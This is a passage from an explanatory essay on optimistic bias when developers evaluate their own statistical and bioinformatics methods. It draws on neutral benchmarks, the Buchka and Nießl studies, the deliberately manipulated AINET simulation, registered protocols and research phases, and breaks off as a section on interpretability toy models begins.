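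Incentives are harder to fix. Only 12 of the 55 comparisons in the 2013 survey were pure comparisons, and researchers may reasonably doubt that journals will publish one. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) argue that good comparison studies are usually widely read and cited, so publishing them should not harm a journal's standing. They also propose that developers publish disappointing methods as entries in large comparisons, where a poor result would still be useful. These are arguments for changing editorial habits, and the survey gives no evidence that those habits were changing. DREAM offered a more immediate reward, since its best teams could describe their methods in a collection of papers in the journal PLoS ONE. Even so, participation was uneven. Only four teams entered the DREAM3 challenge on how cells respond to chemical signals, so first place there is little evidence of how the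 winning method compares with those that were not entered.

Neutral authors also have to make debatable choices. They cannot draw a random sample of data sets, because most fields have no complete register and every public collection is selective. Two neutral studies of the same question may therefore disagree. The 2013 paper treats this as a reason to run more comparisons and combine them in meta-analyses. The 2017 paper adds that researchers should set the rules for including data sets in advance, possibly in a registered protocol, and report every data set they later leave out.

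Some of these choices look minor but can change a ranking. If a program crashes on a difficult data set, leaving out that data set makes the program look better than it is. The 2017 paper suggests giving the program the score of the worst method, or of a simple reference method that serves as a placebo. A reference method also helps readers interpret error rates. If 5 per cent of patients relapse, a rule that predicts "no relapse" for everyone is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, so a classifier with the same error rate is no improvement. The simple rule that Prill and colleagues tried in DREAM3 served a similar purpose, and most teams did not reach its score.

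A neutral study's choices can still be wrong, but the authors of different neutral studies have no common interest in the outcome. If many neutral teams choose their data sets somewhat arbitrarily, the choices will favor different methods in different studies, and combining the results should cancel out some of the error. When developers choose the data sets, the choices favor the new method in each paper, so the error doesn't cancel out in the same way.

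### Benchmarks after the answers are public

DREAM grew after its early rounds. In *DREAMTools*, Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016) report that it ran about four challenges a year and had expanded to subjects such as breast cancer survival. Their software lets researchers score a new method on about 80 per cent of the past challenges. This is convenient for developers, but it turns a blind test into an ordinary benchmark, on which they can try successive versions of a method. The organisers of two DREAM challenges, on leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease, did not release the answers. CASP can release its answers without this problem because each round uses new proteins.

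Neutral comparisons also go out of date when a method is succeeded by a new version. In July 2026, Zhu, Bernhart and colleagues introduced *metilene3*, a successor to metilene that handles several conditions at once. Some of its developers also worked on metilene. The 2020 blind comparison could not include metilene3, and metilene's success there is only weak evidence of how well the new version performs.

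Open Problems in Single-Cell Analysis, a community project for methods that analyse measurements of individual cells, tries to keep its comparisons current by letting contributors add methods, data sets and measures to a shared benchmark. A developer who submits a method therefore does not control the rest of the study design. But the data are public, so developers can still tune their methods to them before submitting.

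## How large the bias is and what causes it, 2021 to 2022

Many neutral comparisons include two methods that the developers of one had already compared, so they can also be used to measure the bias in method papers. Buchka and colleagues (2021) used this overlap to estimate the bias for one task in genetics. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) looked for the causes of the bias by testing four published methods on study designs that other developers had chosen.

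### The same pairs of methods in two kinds of comparison

Buchka and colleagues studied methods for correcting technical variation in data from the Illumina 450K chip, which measures methylation at about 450,000 places in the human genome. Researchers have to make this correction before they can analyse the data. Developers had proposed dozens of methods, and both they and others had compared them extensively.

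Buchka and colleagues collected pairs of methods from 27 papers. In each pair, the newer method's developers had compared it with the older one, and at least one later paper, whose authors had developed neither method, compared the same two. Some of these later papers only compared existing methods, and others introduced a third method. For every comparison, Buchka and colleagues recorded whether the newer method ranked above the older one.

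Unlike the earlier survey of 57 papers, this design can account for real progress, because it looks at the same pair of methods in both kinds of comparison. Any real advantage of the newer method is present in both, so it can't explain a higher win rate in the papers that introduced it.

| Unit counted | Pairs of methods | Newer method better in introducing comparisons | Newer method better in neutral comparisons |
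|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Substudies | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. A substudy is one of several comparisons within a paper, each usually of a different aspect of the methods. The count by papers leaves out substudies that covered only some of a paper's methods.

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons. They won 64.3 per cent, so the field seems to have made progress, though less than its method papers suggested. The developers' win rate was 30 percentage points higher than the neutral rate when counted by paper, and 22 points higher when counted by substudy.

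Much of the difference between 30 and 22 could arise because a method can lose a few substudies and still come out ahead in the paper overall. Suppose that each paper contains three independent substudies and that the method with more wins ranks higher. A method that wins 83.2 per cent of substudies, as developers reported for their own methods, would then win 92 per cent of papers, and one that wins 61.2 per cent would win 67 per cent. These figures are close to those in the table, so the two gaps probably reflect the same bias, measured by paper and by substudy.

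The 94.7 per cent comes from only 19 comparisons. If the newer method had a 64.3 per cent chance of winning each one independently, it would win 18 or more about 0.3 per cent of the time. However, the results are not independent, because one paper can supply several pairs and one method can appear in several pairs. Buchka and colleagues considered confidence intervals impossible for this reason. The neutral rate also gives more weight to pairs that many later authors tested than to pairs that only one paper tested again.

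The study by Buchka and colleagues has other limits. The person who extracted the results knew which comparisons came from developers and expected those to be favourable, which may have affected his reading of unclear graphs. Authors often tested the methods as part of longer pipelines that differed between papers. Buchka and colleagues counted only wins, so their data do not show how large the differences in performance were. Some reversals may have been near-ties, and other methods may have lost most of their lead but still counted as winners. They also studied a single task, did not search the literature systematically, and presented their results as an illustration.

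Even the full gap would not show that developers had adjusted their comparisons. If every group ran one fair comparison and published only wins, some wins would be due to luck, and later authors would fail to repeat them. So the paired design can separate real progress from an inflated win rate, but it cannot show what inflated it.

### Swapping designs between developers

Nießl and colleagues call their experiment cross-design validation. They took two methods for the same task and first repeated each one's original evaluation to check that they could reproduce it. They then ran each method on the other developers' study design. They had not developed any of the methods themselves, and they fixed the settings before seeing the results.

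The experimenters considered only papers with published, working R code for the whole evaluation. Most candidates failed this requirement, often because they included code for the method but not for the comparison. The experimenters stopped when they had two papers for each of two tasks. Developers who publish all their code may be more careful than average, so the sample could understate the problem.

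| Method | Task | Result on its developers' design | Result on the other design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Finding cancer subtypes | Clearly first | Among the three worst of eight methods on one criterion, and no better than fourth on either average |
| NEMO | Finding cancer subtypes | First or joint first on three of four criteria | First |
| SFMEB | Finding genes that differ | First in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
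| MBCdeg2 | Finding genes that differ | Good in most settings, with some failures | Worse than every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

### Cancer subtypes

PINSPlus and NEMO sort patients with the same cancer into groups, using their gene activity, methylation and microRNA (small molecules that help regulate genes). Nobody knows the true subtypes, so the developers of both methods checked whether the groups differed in survival. NEMO's developers also compared the groups on up to six clinical variables, such as age at diagnosis.

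Both teams took their data from the same public source, The Cancer Genome Atlas. PINSPlus's developers compared their method with three competing methods on 34 data sets, one for each cancer type or combination of types. NEMO's developers compared theirs with nine competing methods on 10 data sets. Nießl and colleagues could run seven of those nine.

PINSPlus and NEMO each did better than the other on the design chosen by its own developers. On PINSPlus's design, PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in 25 of the 34 data sets, and in 21 of these it had the smallest p-value of the four methods originally compared. On the same 34 data sets, NEMO beat the other three original methods but found significant survival differences in only 16. On NEMO's design, which has 10 data sets, PINSPlus ranked fourth in the average number of clinical variables that differed between groups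 and sixth on the average survival result, and NEMO found more significant survival differences than PINSPlus.

Nießl and colleagues tried all eight combinations of the two teams' data sets, competing methods and criteria to find out which part of the design mattered. PINSPlus ranked first on survival whenever they used its developers' data, regardless of the competing methods and survival criterion, but it was among the worst when they used the data of NEMO's developers.

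All ten cancers in NEMO's design were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus design, where PINSPlus had found significant survival differences for nine of the ten. The choice of cancers therefore cannot explain PINSPlus's fall, which Nießl and colleagues attribute mainly to how the two teams prepared the data. For breast cancer, the PINSPlus version has 622 patients and 363,763 methylation measurements per patient. The NEMO version has 621 patients but only 5,000 methylation measurements per patient, because NEMO's developers kept the ones that varied most. For one type of lung cancer, the PINSPlus version has 110 patients and the NEMO version has 341. Such preparation steps are easy to overlook but can change a ranking completely.

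NEMO's results were more stable. It ranked first or second on every criterion in six of the eight combinations, and fell considerably in only one, on two criteria. Its developers had published a comparison of existing methods in 2018, which they intended to be neutral, and they added NEMO's results to it in 2019, so the design was fixed before they evaluated NEMO. This fits the idea that a design chosen in advance gives more durable results, although one method is very little evidence for it.

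### Genes that differ between two groups

SFMEB and MBCdeg are methods for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, like the t-test in the earlier example. Their developers tested them mainly on simulated data, where the simulation determines which genes differ. Both teams used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen gene that differs above a randomly chosen gene that does not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

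The simulators differed in many ways. SFMEB's developers used between 15,000 and 29,800 genes, and in some settings only one sample per group. Most of their settings included genes that were active in one group and silent in the other. MBCdeg's developers used 10,000 genes and three samples per group in the settings that Nießl and colleagues took from their paper, and varied only the share of genes that differed between groups and the share of those that were more active in the first group. Nießl and colleagues left out the settings in which MBCdeg's developers had varied the size of the differences or simulated three groups.

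On the MBCdeg design, SFMEB's median AUC was about 0.65 in every setting, below its lowest median of 0.72 on its own developers' design. It clearly outperformed the other methods in 5 of the 24 settings, where many genes differed between groups and most of these were more active in the same group. SFMEB's score hardly changed between settings, and it came first in these five because the other methods did much worse there.

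In *Differential expression analysis using a model-based gene clustering algorithm for RNA-seq data*, Osabe, Shimizu and Kadota (2021) built MBCdeg on an existing program that sorts genes into clusters with similar patterns. With two groups, MBCdeg normally forms three clusters: genes more active in the first group, genes more active in the second, and genes that do not differ. It treats the cluster whose centre differs least between the groups as the unchanged one, and ranks genes by how unlikely they are to belong to it. If it picks the wrong cluster, it puts the unchanged genes near the top of the list, and the AUC can fall far below 0.5.

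Osabe and colleagues had seen this happen in their own simulations when 55 per cent or more of the genes differed, and discussed it at length. In 12 of the 15 settings that SFMEB's developers used, 60 per cent of the genes differed in at least part of the simulated data. MBCdeg2, the version Nießl and colleagues focused on, had extremely low AUCs in four of the 15 settings, and in all four at least 60 per cent of the genes differed. A careful reader of the original paper could have predicted these four failures, but they do not account for all ten settings in which MBCdeg2 performed worse than every rival method.

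Changing the competing methods had little effect on the ranks of SFMEB or MBCdeg2, partly because the two designs used similar competing methods. Most of the difference in ranks came from the data, as it did with the cancer subtypes.

Osabe and colleagues tried to avoid an easy test. They generated their data with the software package for TCC, a rival method that should do well on such data, and regarded MBCdeg's wins over TCC as their main contribution. But the package came from the same research group, and two of MBCdeg's three authors, Shimizu and Kadota, had helped to develop TCC.

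One mistake in the SFMEB paper worked against its authors' own method. The software they used to calculate the AUC sometimes reversed the scale automatically, turning a poor score of 0.3 into 0.7. When Nießl and colleagues corrected this, the scores of some competing methods fell and SFMEB's did not, so SFMEB's lead grew under the design its developers had used. The developers missed this mistake even though they had good reason to look for faults that made competing methods look better.

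### Four explanations of the gap

Nießl and colleagues discuss four reasons a method may do worse on somebody else's study design: the original developers fitted the design to the method, fitted the method to the design, were more skilled at using the method, or intended it for a different purpose. The last two could cause worse results even if every developer were impartial.

Developers fit a benchmark's design to their method when they choose data on which they expect it to perform best, or drop unfavourable results after seeing them. Nießl and colleagues found no sign of this in the four papers, whose authors had mostly given reasons for their choices, but they could not rule it out. Such fitting is least likely for NEMO, because the design of its benchmark already existed.

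Fitting a method to a design is harder to avoid, because developers have to try a method out to improve it. Using an older design does not prevent this. NEMO's developers had published results for ten data sets a year before they introduced NEMO, so they could have used those results to learn what works on those data. MBCdeg is built on a clustering program that other researchers had developed for a different task, so that part of the method cannot have been fitted to the simulations of Osabe and colleagues.

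Skill matters because most methods have settings that the user must choose. When Nießl and colleagues repeated an original evaluation, they used its developers' settings. On the new design, they had to carry over old settings or choose new ones, and the developers might have chosen better. For example, Nießl and colleagues suggest that PINSPlus's developers might have rescaled the measurements before using NEMO's data. For MBCdeg2, they tried different numbers of clusters in the cases where three clusters might be unsuitable, but its AUC did not improve. This makes it less likely that they chose the number of clusters badly, but they could have made other mistakes.

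Even experienced developers can disagree about settings. Both teams that worked on cancer subtypes included the competing method SNF, which compares each patient with similar patients, called neighbours. PINSPlus's developers used 20 neighbours and allowed at most 5 subtypes, while NEMO's developers used a tenth of the patients as neighbours and allowed up to 15 subtypes. The two versions of SNF often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

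A method may also do worse because a new study's design does not test its strengths. SFMEB's developers stress that it does not need normalisation, the step that makes samples with different total counts comparable. This helps when normalisation is likely to go wrong, as in some of their own simulations, but it helped little in the MBCdeg paper's simulations. NEMO can handle patients for whom one type of measurement is missing, and its lead in the original paper was largest on such data. Nießl and colleagues had to leave those data out because PINSPlus cannot handle them.

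It is often hard to tell whether a new design falls outside a method's intended use. Osabe and colleagues, for example, did not state whether MBCdeg was meant for comparisons with one sample per group. Some of its losses on SFMEB's design are a fair criticism if it was, but irrelevant to its intended users if it was not. Developers can more easily dismiss a later failure as misuse when they have described a method's purpose less precisely.

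Neither study can fully separate these four explanations, because all of them would lower the newer method's win rate. In the papers that Buchka and colleagues collected, the data, the people and often the purpose changed together between the comparison that introduced a method and the later ones.

By changing one part of the design at a time, Nießl and colleagues showed that the drop came mainly from the data and much less from the competing methods or the criteria. But PINSPlus may have done badly on NEMO's data because its developers had tuned it to their own version of the data, because the experimenters used unsuitable settings, or because it was never meant for data reduced in that way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also compared each method's original design with only one alternative, so it cannot show whether the original was unusually favourable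 or the alternative unusually hard.

In some experiments, such as the one by Jelizarow and colleagues and a later one with an invented method called AINET, researchers deliberately tuned a method. These experiments isolate the two kinds of fitting, but only for methods tuned this way.

### What a decisive test would need

*Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025) is the doctoral thesis of Christina Sauer, who led the cross-design experiment under her earlier name, Nießl. She defines optimistic bias as a systematic difference between the conclusions that researchers reach and those that neutral researchers would reach on the same question, in the direction the original researchers hoped for. By this definition, a single failed repetition is weak evidence of bias. Better evidence would come from several neutral teams repeating the study with the same question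 but making their own reasonable choices about everything else, if the original result were consistently more favourable than theirs.

Sauer sees two obstacles. First, authors rarely state their question precisely enough for others to know which changes to the study would still address it. If a simulation has three samples per group, for example, a repetition with eight may test the same claim or a new one. Second, the neutral teams would need to be as skilled with each method as the original authors, and nobody has a good way to measure that skill. The people who know a method best also tend to like it, so a team that is both neutral and equally skilled may be impossible to find.

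These obstacles make it hard to establish bias in any one paper, but they matter less to a user choosing between methods. A non-expert whose data differ from the developers' can expect worse results than the method paper reported, whatever the reason for the gap. Nießl and colleagues therefore suggest that tests by non-experts may be even more important than tests by experts.

### Evidence since 2022

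No larger study with Buchka and colleagues' paired design appears to have followed, so the best estimate of the gap still comes from one task. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) provides related evidence from physics, reviewing research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Some methods that had succeeded on one equation did worse when other researchers changed the equation or its parameters, and one result did not reproduce under nearly identical conditions. These examples suggest that the problem extends beyond biology, but they do not provide a comparable estimate of its size because the review did not follow a defined set of method pairs from introducing papers to neutral ones.

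MBCdeg's developers responded to its poor result with a new version, MBCdeg3, but again tested it on their own simulation framework. Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023), in *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data*, cited the cross-design experiment as one of several studies in which more than half of the genes differed, and introduced MBCdeg3 to handle such data better. It beat its rivals in most of the framework's conditions, but they did not test it on the simulations of SFMEB's developers, on which MBCdeg2 had done badly.

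Ichikawa and Kadota (2024), in *MBCdeg4*, used the framework again for a fourth version, which differs from MBCdeg2 in the factors it uses to correct for differences between samples. They argue that the clustering program was designed for the factors in MBCdeg2, and call the use of the other kind in MBCdeg4 erroneous. MBCdeg4 nevertheless performs better in their simulations when most genes differ and nearly all of these are more active in the same group. The change may also help with real data of this kind, or it may only suit the simulator. Ichikawa and Kadota had not yet compared the two versions directly on real data, and they advise users to prefer MBCdeg2 when fewer than half of the genes are known to differ.

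Sauer quotes a 2023 preprint in which MBCdeg's developers wrote that they had claimed high potential performance for the method, as other method papers do, because journals usually accept a new method only if it has some merits. The published version left this remark out.

Researchers disagree about how readers should treat a new method's first evaluation. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that it should count as provisional, with few exceptions, because developers are not neutral and usually lack the earlier evidence needed to plan a rigorous test. Sauer is wary of a more radical proposal to treat such evaluations as mere illustrations, since authors might then feel free to lower their standards while readers continued to treat the results as evidence. A method with an undeserved early reputation can spread quickly, partly because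 later developers compare their own methods with it.

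## Simulations adjusted until a method wins, and registered protocols

A developer who tests a method on real data can leave out existing data sets on which it does badly, but adding a new one may require a new laboratory study. With simulated data, she can change one line of a program and have a thousand new data sets within minutes. She can change the correct answer planted in the data as well as the measurements.

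*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* warns that simulations leave researchers considerably more freedom than other experiments do. Statisticians rely heavily on simulations. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* surveyed 115 articles from 2023 that tested methods on data, and 100 of them used only simulated data.

A developer can remove nearly all the random error from her method's measured lead by averaging it over thousands of simulated data sets. The lead will then be statistically solid even if she used trial and error to find a simulation design in which her method wins.

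### A method invented to gain nothing

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed what a researcher can do with this freedom. They invented a prediction method that they did not expect to improve on existing ones, registered and carried out a plan for testing it, and then deliberately departed from the plan.

The task was to predict whether a patient will have some event, such as a disease, from *p* measured variables. Logistic regression, the standard method, gives each variable a coefficient *β<sub>j</sub>* and turns the weighted sum of the variables into a probability. With many variables and few events, it tends to fit chance patterns. The elastic net reduces this problem by penalising large coefficients. Its penalty is

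λ[α Σ|*β<sub>j</sub>*| + ½(1 − α) Σ*β<sub>j</sub>*²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the balance between its two parts.

The invented method, the adaptive importance elastic net (AINET), multiplies each variable's part of the penalty by a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* = 1 − IMP<sub>*j*</sub>/ΣIMP<sub>*k*</sub>, where IMP<sub>*j*</sub> is the variable's importance according to a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Important variables thus get a lighter penalty, but the weights for *p* variables always average 1 − 1/*p*, which is 0.98 for 50 variables. Unless a few variables account for most of the importance, all the weights are close to 1 and AINET is almost the same as the elastic net.

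The registered data-generating process was

*X* ~ N<sub>*p*</sub>(0, Σ), *β* ~ N<sub>*p*</sub>(0, *I*), *Y* | *x* ~ Bernoulli(expit(*β*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sup>T</sup>*β*))

with expit(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). In words, the computer draws each patient's variables *X* from bell curves with variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair. It draws the coefficients *β* from independent bell curves, once per simulated data set. The function expit turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and a biased coin with that probability decides whether the patient has the event (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0).

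Pawel and colleagues varied the number of patients *n* (100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000), the baseline rate of events (1, 5 or 10 per cent), the correlation ρ (0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.95), and the number of events per variable (20, 10, 1 or 0.5). For a given *n* and event rate, the number of events per variable determines the number of variables *p*. A thousand patients with a 5 per cent event rate have about 50 events, so 10 events per variable means 5 variables and 0.5 means 100. Of the 192 possible combinations, they kept the 128 that had 2 to 100 variables.

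The protocol specified four competing methods: logistic regression, the elastic net, the random forest, and the adaptive elastic net, which takes its penalty weights from a preliminary regression. It called for 2,000 simulated data sets per scenario, a number chosen to keep random error small, and for tests on 10,000 further patients each time. The main criterion was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

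The registered study confirmed the researchers' expectation. AINET and the elastic net performed almost identically in every scenario. Logistic regression beat AINET in most scenarios, although AINET did better in those with 100 patients, an event rate of at least 5 per cent and at most one event per variable. AINET beat the adaptive elastic net in almost every scenario, and its results against the random forest were mixed.

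Logistic regression's success is unsurprising, because the data came from a logistic regression model. Registering the data-generating process in advance prevented the researchers from adjusting it to suit AINET, but did not make it equally fair to all five methods.

### Three changes and the excuses for them

In the registered process, every variable affected the outcome, and none had a non-linear effect. Pawel and colleagues first added a non-linear effect and scenarios in which only a few variables mattered. AINET then outperformed logistic regression when few variables mattered, the non-linear effect was present and there were few events per variable. An author could easily defend the new process as more realistic, since many medical measurements are unrelated to a given disease and risk often does not rise in a straight line.

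AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, if at all, so Pawel and colleagues next dropped the elastic net from the comparison. It was the most informative method to compare with AINET because the two differ only in the weights. Without it, readers cannot tell whether AINET's lead over logistic regression comes from the new idea or from the ordinary penalty. Pawel and colleagues suggest that an author could excuse the omission by saying that the remaining methods cover the whole range of flexibility, with logistic regression less flexible than AINET, the random forest more flexible, and the adaptive elastic net about equally flexible.

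AINET still did not outperform the other methods in some scenarios, so the last change was to report only the scenarios with few events per variable. The author could justify this by saying that journals want concise papers, or by describing AINET in hindsight as a method for data with many variables and few patients.

After these changes, a useless modification of the elastic net looked better than three established methods. The numbers in such a paper would be correct, and anyone who reran its code would get the same results. But the final code would not show that the authors had tried another process first or removed a competing method.

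Even the unaltered study offered many opportunities for selective reporting. It used six measures of performance, so with four rivals and 128 scenarios there were 3,072 comparisons. In some of the scenarios with very few patients and rare events, the choice between two similar measures reversed the result. AINET did worse than logistic regression and the random forest on the Brier score, but better on the scaled Brier score, which compares a method with predicting the overall event rate for everyone. Pawel and colleagues advise caution about these scenarios, but an author who wanted AINET to come out ahead could have reported only the scaled score.

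### A catalogue of questionable practices

Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable research practices in simulation studies, of which seven concern design, eight execution and five reporting. Most of the execution practices exploit something the design left open.

| Part of the study | What the design leaves vague | What researchers may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the study should find out | Switch from prediction to estimation if the favoured method estimates better |
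| Data-generating process | How the computer produces the data | Change the noise, the number of variables or the size of effects until the method wins |
| Competing methods | Which methods to include, with which settings | Remove strong rivals, add weak ones, or tune only the favoured method |
| Criteria | Which quantity and measure to use | Switch to a measure on which the method does better |
| Failed runs | What to do when a method produces no result | Try several rules for excluding or replacing failures |
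| Repetitions | How many data sets to simulate, and why | Stop when the result is favourable, or choose a favourable seed (the number that starts the random number generator) |

In their reports, researchers may present decisions as planned when they made them after seeing the results. They may also leave out unfavourable results or the random error that comes from simulating a limited number of data sets. The list ends with failing to share the code and describing the study too vaguely for others to repeat it.

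Many of these practices can be legitimate. A developer may vary the data-generating process to find out when her method works, and readers can learn from the results if she reports both the original and the altered ones. The problem is reporting only the favourable results. Pawel and colleagues judge a few practices more harshly, including trying out different rules for handling failed runs and searching for a random seed that gives favourable results, because these are hard to justify as ways of learning about a method.

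They do not accuse researchers of bad faith. People tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at finding reasons for what they want to do. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) quotes a similar remark made by the statistician Bradley Efron in 2001. Efron thought it "easy to inadvertently cheat" in a simulation, by choosing favourable examples or putting less effort into the old standard method than into the new one.

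Peer reviewers can catch some of this. A reviewer who knows the elastic net would probably ask why the AINET comparison omits it. But reviewers can't tell from a manuscript whether its authors switched criteria.

### Registered protocols and shuffled labels

Pre-registration makes such switches visible because researchers publish a time-stamped plan before they know the results, and readers can later compare it with the paper. Pawel and colleagues put their protocol on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A reader who compared it with the manipulated version of the study would notice that the data-generating process had changed and that a competing method and some scenarios were missing.

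Researchers may hesitate to commit to a protocol because they cannot foresee every problem. Pawel and colleagues recommend running a small pilot study first, disclosing it, and publishing any later change to the protocol with a date and a reason. Under their own protocol, they would leave out runs in which a method failed, report how often this happened, and consider changing a scenario if more than 10 per cent of its runs failed.

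Blinding can protect the analysis as well as the search for errors. The analysts see the methods under shuffled labels and learn which is which only after they have settled the analysis. Particle physicists routinely use blinded analysis to keep their expectations from influencing their results. Unlike a strict protocol, blinding lets analysts change their plans after seeing the data, because they do not know which method a change will help. However, the labels may not hide much. In the AINET study, two of the five methods would have had almost identical results, and AINET's inventors could have guessed which two. Having one team simulate the data and another analyse them, as Kreutz and colleagues did, gives stronger protection if the second team has no stake in any method.

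Researchers can also work with the developers of competing methods. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* recommends adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together. A developer of the elastic net, for example, would probably not have agreed to leave it out.

Pawel and colleagues also want reviewers to ask under what conditions a method should fail, and not to be satisfied with a paper in which it always wins. For AINET, those conditions include large samples from the registered process, on which logistic regression did best. Journals could reward registered simulations with a badge. A similar scheme in psychology led to a large increase in registered protocols.

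Pawel and colleagues doubt, however, that protocols will work as well for simulations as for studies of people or animals. A researcher can try different simulations in private until she finds one that favours her method, and only then write and register the protocol. The inventor of AINET could have registered the sparse, non-linear process, the three remaining rivals and the scenarios with few events per variable, and her paper would have matched her protocol perfectly.

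The time stamp on a registered protocol proves that the protocol is older than the paper, but not that it is older than the first results. A simulation may take only an afternoon, so researchers could run it privately before registering the protocol. Doing the same with a clinical trial would be much harder, because it would need hundreds of patients and several years. Pawel and colleagues still support registration because it ensures at least some transparency, but they admit that its effect on simulation studies is unknown.

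Later work has tried to narrow this gap. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for registering simulations, which did not exist when Pawel and colleagues wrote their protocol. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* suggests that every protocol should state which preliminary simulations the researchers have run and what they already know about the data-generating process. A researcher could still lie about her private trials, but one who had not thought of them as part of the study would have to report them.

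### How a method's creation leaks into its test

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research* applies the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research, drawn from other sciences, to the testing of methods. Exploratory research looks for patterns and may begin without a definite hypothesis. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed beforehand, usually on new data and in a study designed to test it. For example, an exploratory study might look for conditions in which AINET performs well. A confirmatory study might test whether AINET has a lower Brier score than the elastic net when a patient's risk depends on only a few of 50 variables.

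The paper argues that first evaluations of new methods are nearly always exploratory, because developers are not neutral, lack earlier evidence, and let information from creating a method leak into its test. This leakage is most direct when developers test a method on the same data or simulator they used to refine it.

Simulating fresh data with a new seed does not solve this, because the new simulated patients follow the same rule and a method that suits the rule will win again. The paper therefore warns that repeating an exploratory study with a different seed or slightly different settings does not make it confirmatory.

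Leakage can also be indirect. A developer may never run her method on a well-known data set while designing it, but she may know from other people's papers which methods do well on that data set and why. This knowledge can influence her design without her noticing.

Of the 115 articles in the survey, 106 proposed at least one of the methods or variants they evaluated. This proportion may be lower elsewhere, because the survey's two journals, Biometrical Journal and Statistics in Medicine, emphasise new methods. None of the articles described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. Yet many authors reported that their results were "as expected", so they evidently had expectations they had not written down.

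The paper calls exploratory findings "pseudo-confirmatory" when authors present them as the result of testing a hypothesis. An example would be describing AINET as a method for data with many variables and few patients after finding that it looks best on such data.

*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* argues that simulations need rigour even if everyone regards them as exploratory, because many end with advice that users follow. One simulation study led to the rule that a logistic regression needs ten events per variable. The rule has more than 8,000 citations, although other researchers later failed to replicate the study behind it.

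Much research lies somewhere between exploration and confirmation. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research* gives the example of a comparison of methods for predicting cancer survival. The researchers who ran it, some of whom also worked on the paper, fixed the data sets, the methods and much else beforehand, and aimed to be neutral. Their plan still left them some decisions to make along the way, and a later study found that such decisions could change the results considerably.

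### Phases of research on a method

If first evaluations are exploratory, developers can still publish them, provided that readers know this. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) proposes four phases of research on a method, modelled on those of drug trials. In phase I, according to the published version (2023), researchers propose a new idea and support it, for example with logical reasoning or proofs. In phase II, they test the method in a narrow setting, with a few simulated scenarios or example data sets. In phase III, they compare it with other methods in many settings, as neutrally as possible. By the end of phase IV, they know when to prefer the method and when to avoid it, partly because they have found the conditions in which it breaks down.

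Heinze and colleagues illustrate the phases with Firth's correction, a technique that reduces errors in estimated coefficients. David Firth published the theory in 1993. In 2002, Heinze and a colleague applied it to logistic regressions in which a variable perfectly separates patients with the event from those without it. Broader simulation studies followed in 2016 and 2017, and a review of the causes and consequences of such separation in 2018. The correction took 25 years to reach phase IV, and most methods never reach it. Heinze and colleagues also examined one volume of each of four biostatistics journals and found mostly phase I studies in one, mostly phase II studies in the other three, and very few phase IV studies overall.

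Under this scheme, a developer's own simulation is a normal part of phase II. AINET's inventors could have honestly reported that it predicts better than logistic regression when few variables matter, one effect is non-linear and events are scarce, and that it has little or no advantage over the elastic net. Few people would then have used AINET, but the paper could have saved other researchers from trying the same idea. Heinze and colleagues want journals to publish such negative results if the authors can explain why the method does not work.

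It is not yet clear how reliably people can assign papers to phases, and Heinze and colleagues say that the definitions need more work. A phase label also helps only readers who understand it. Bartoš and colleagues observe that specialists generally recognise a simulation in a method paper as a mere proof of concept, but users looking for a method may not.

### Separating new simulations from new methods

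Bartoš and colleagues also accept developers' own simulations as early evidence. For stronger claims, they propose a shared, continually updated collection of simulations. A developer with a new method would run it on the data-generating processes already in the collection, and a researcher with a new process would run all the existing methods on it. Like a protocol, this addresses the problem of private trials, but it does so by no longer having the developer of a method write the test. They recognise, however, that developers may tune their methods to game an overall ranking.

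Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype for methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies with striking results. The prototype uses four sets of simulations from earlier papers. Bartoš helped develop one of the competing methods, RoBMA, and discloses this, adding that other researchers developed all the data-generating processes.

However, the benchmark's builders added new measures of performance, including the positive likelihood ratio, which compares how often a method reports an effect when there is one with how often it does so when there is none. RoBMA was the only method that did not score poorly on this measure on average. The measure is reasonable, and others can recalculate the ranking with a different one because the simulated data and results are public. But a developer of RoBMA had helped choose the measure on which it won, even though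 he had not written the simulations.

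## Interpretability methods and toy models from the same groups, 2022 to 2026

In biology and statistics, the bias became visible when other people tested a method on designs its developers had not chosen. Interpretability repeats this pattern only if the same people built the method and its testbed, they use results from that testbed to claim that their method is better than others, and the claim weakens when other people test the method on designs they chose themselves.

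The first condition shows only that developers had an opportunity to favour their method. The second matters because developers who use the testbed merely to show that their method can work have no lead over other methods to exaggerate. The third is the hardest to check because somebody has to repeat the test on a different design, and few people in interpretability have done so.

### Sparse autoencoders and artificial features

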